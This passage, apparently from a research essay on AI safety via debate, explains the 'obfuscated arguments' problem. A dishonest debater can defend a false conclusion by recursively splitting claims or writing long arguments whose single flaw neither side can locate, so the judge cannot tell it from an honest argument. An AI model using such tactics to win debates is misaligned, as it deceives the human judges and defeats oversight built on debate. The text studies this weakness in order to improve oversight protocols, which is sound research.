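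2. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are faulty.
3. The honest debater can only object that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
4. Whichever step the judge examines will almost certainly turn out to be sound.
5. An honest debater with a long and correct argument is in the same position. The opponent claims that there is a mistake somewhere, cannot say where, and every step the judge examines is sound.

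The judge therefore sees nearly the same thing in both cases. The honest side can overcome this if it persuades the judge that any real flaw would have been found by now. But that may be untrue, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or may know it only from experience it can't put into words.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. The honest debater shows that the number isn't prime using a standard test that doesn't require finding any factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could explain that factoring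 is much harder than testing for primes, so failing to find a mistake in the dishonest argument means little. They worried about arguments without such a clear difference in difficulty.

They also give a recipe that works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks some statement A with about a 50% chance of being true and replaces F with two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of the two is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true because its condition doesn't hold. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is. The honest debater can tell which one is false only by working out whether A is true. Whichever claim it challenges, the dishonest debater splits that claim in the same way, using a new statement B.

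After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible final claims, exactly one of which is false. Because a debate follows a single path, the dishonest debater needs only ten uncertain statements to get through it, and doesn't have to know whether any of them is true. An honest debater that guesses at each split will reach the false claim in one of 1,024 debates on average. Each extra round requires one more statement from the dishonest debater and doubles the number of places where the flaw could be. Here the break-even ratio falls below 1, and it keeps falling as the argument gets longer.

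The same thing happens when the dishonest debater writes the argument out in full. Suppose it has 1,000 plausible steps, one of them wrong, and the honest debater has the budget to check 50. The chance of finding the error is 50/1,000, or 5%. A 95% chance would require checking 950 steps, or 19 times the budget. The judge learns almost nothing from a failed search. If the judge first thought it equally likely that the argument was sound or contained one such error, 50 clean checks lower the probability of an error only from 50% to about 49% (0.95/1.95).

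If at least 20 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, the same 50 checks would find an error in the argument for a false conclusion about 64% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. How small is small enough depends on the compute available in training. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and each training debate examines one step at random, the error turns up about once in 1,000 debates on that question, so a much shorter training run will probably never penalise it.

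### Debates about physics between people

The problem of obfuscated arguments came out of experiments in which Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before judges who knew less physics. To qualify, judges had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Dishonest debaters at first won by simpler means, such as dodging questions or changing what an ambiguous statement meant. The researchers changed the rules to stop this. Each side had to break its answer into smaller claims, the opponent chose one to dispute, and the debate continued on that claim alone. To deal with ambiguity, the researchers added cross-examination, which let a debater question one of the opponent's teammates about the disputed statement. The teammate had seen the debate only up to that statement, so they couldn't adjust its meaning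 to fit what came later.

Obfuscated arguments were still possible after these changes. As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it without examining every claim.

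Correct arguments looked uncomfortably similar to obfuscated ones. The researchers wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. The two sides' probability estimates for the final claims differed by at most a few percentage points, with one side nearly certain and the other at 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

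This is good evidence that the strategy exists, but it doesn't show how often the strategy would work. Barnes and Christiano published a handful of examples and no win rates. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The strategy's advantage was also less clear in ordinary free-form debates, because a dishonest debater there has easier ways to cause confusion.

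Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's, so that the honest side could point to a contradiction or an unsupported step. The researchers liked the idea and thought practical debates would probably look something like this. But it works only for arguments short enough to write down. This limits debate to the complexity class MA, in which a randomised checker with limited time verifies a proof of limited length, and so falls short of PSPACE, the goal of the 2018 proposal.

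Another suggestion was to debate whether the argument is suspicious. But an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems and feeling that this approach will get messy. A layperson can't check that feeling, so the effort needed to convey it becomes a problem again.

Later protocols try to limit how much computation the honest side needs. Doubly-efficient debate does this assuming the honest debater can carry out the whole argument in a form the judge could check step by step. Prover–estimator debate keeps the honest side's computation comparable to its opponent's, but assumes that small errors in the estimated probabilities of individual claims don't change the conclusion.

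### Short texts and longer arguments

The QuALITY debates leave little room for obfuscation. Both debaters have read the whole story, and a wrong answer usually conflicts with a particular passage that the honest side can quote in a sentence. A debater can make perhaps a dozen claims in three short arguments, few enough for an opponent to examine them all. Khan and colleagues left open how well their approach would work with a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

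Competition mathematics allows somewhat longer arguments, but a critic can still reread an entire solution. Programs are an intermediate case. The claim that a program is correct covers every possible input, so a bug that appears on one input in a million is hard to find by testing but easy to demonstrate once found.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues took another approach to the problem by instructing a proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution. This doesn't reproduce the difficulty of an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can locate the flaw. The proposer could locate the mistake it had planted, and the solution was short enough to search.

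A direct test with language models would use arguments of perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, each containing an error whose position neither debater knows, along with correct arguments of the same lengths. Researchers could then measure how much compute the critic needs to find the error at each length, and whether the judge can tell flawed arguments from correct ones when the critic fails. If the compute needed to find the error grows faster than the compute needed to add steps, giving both debaters larger budgets would help the dishonest side.
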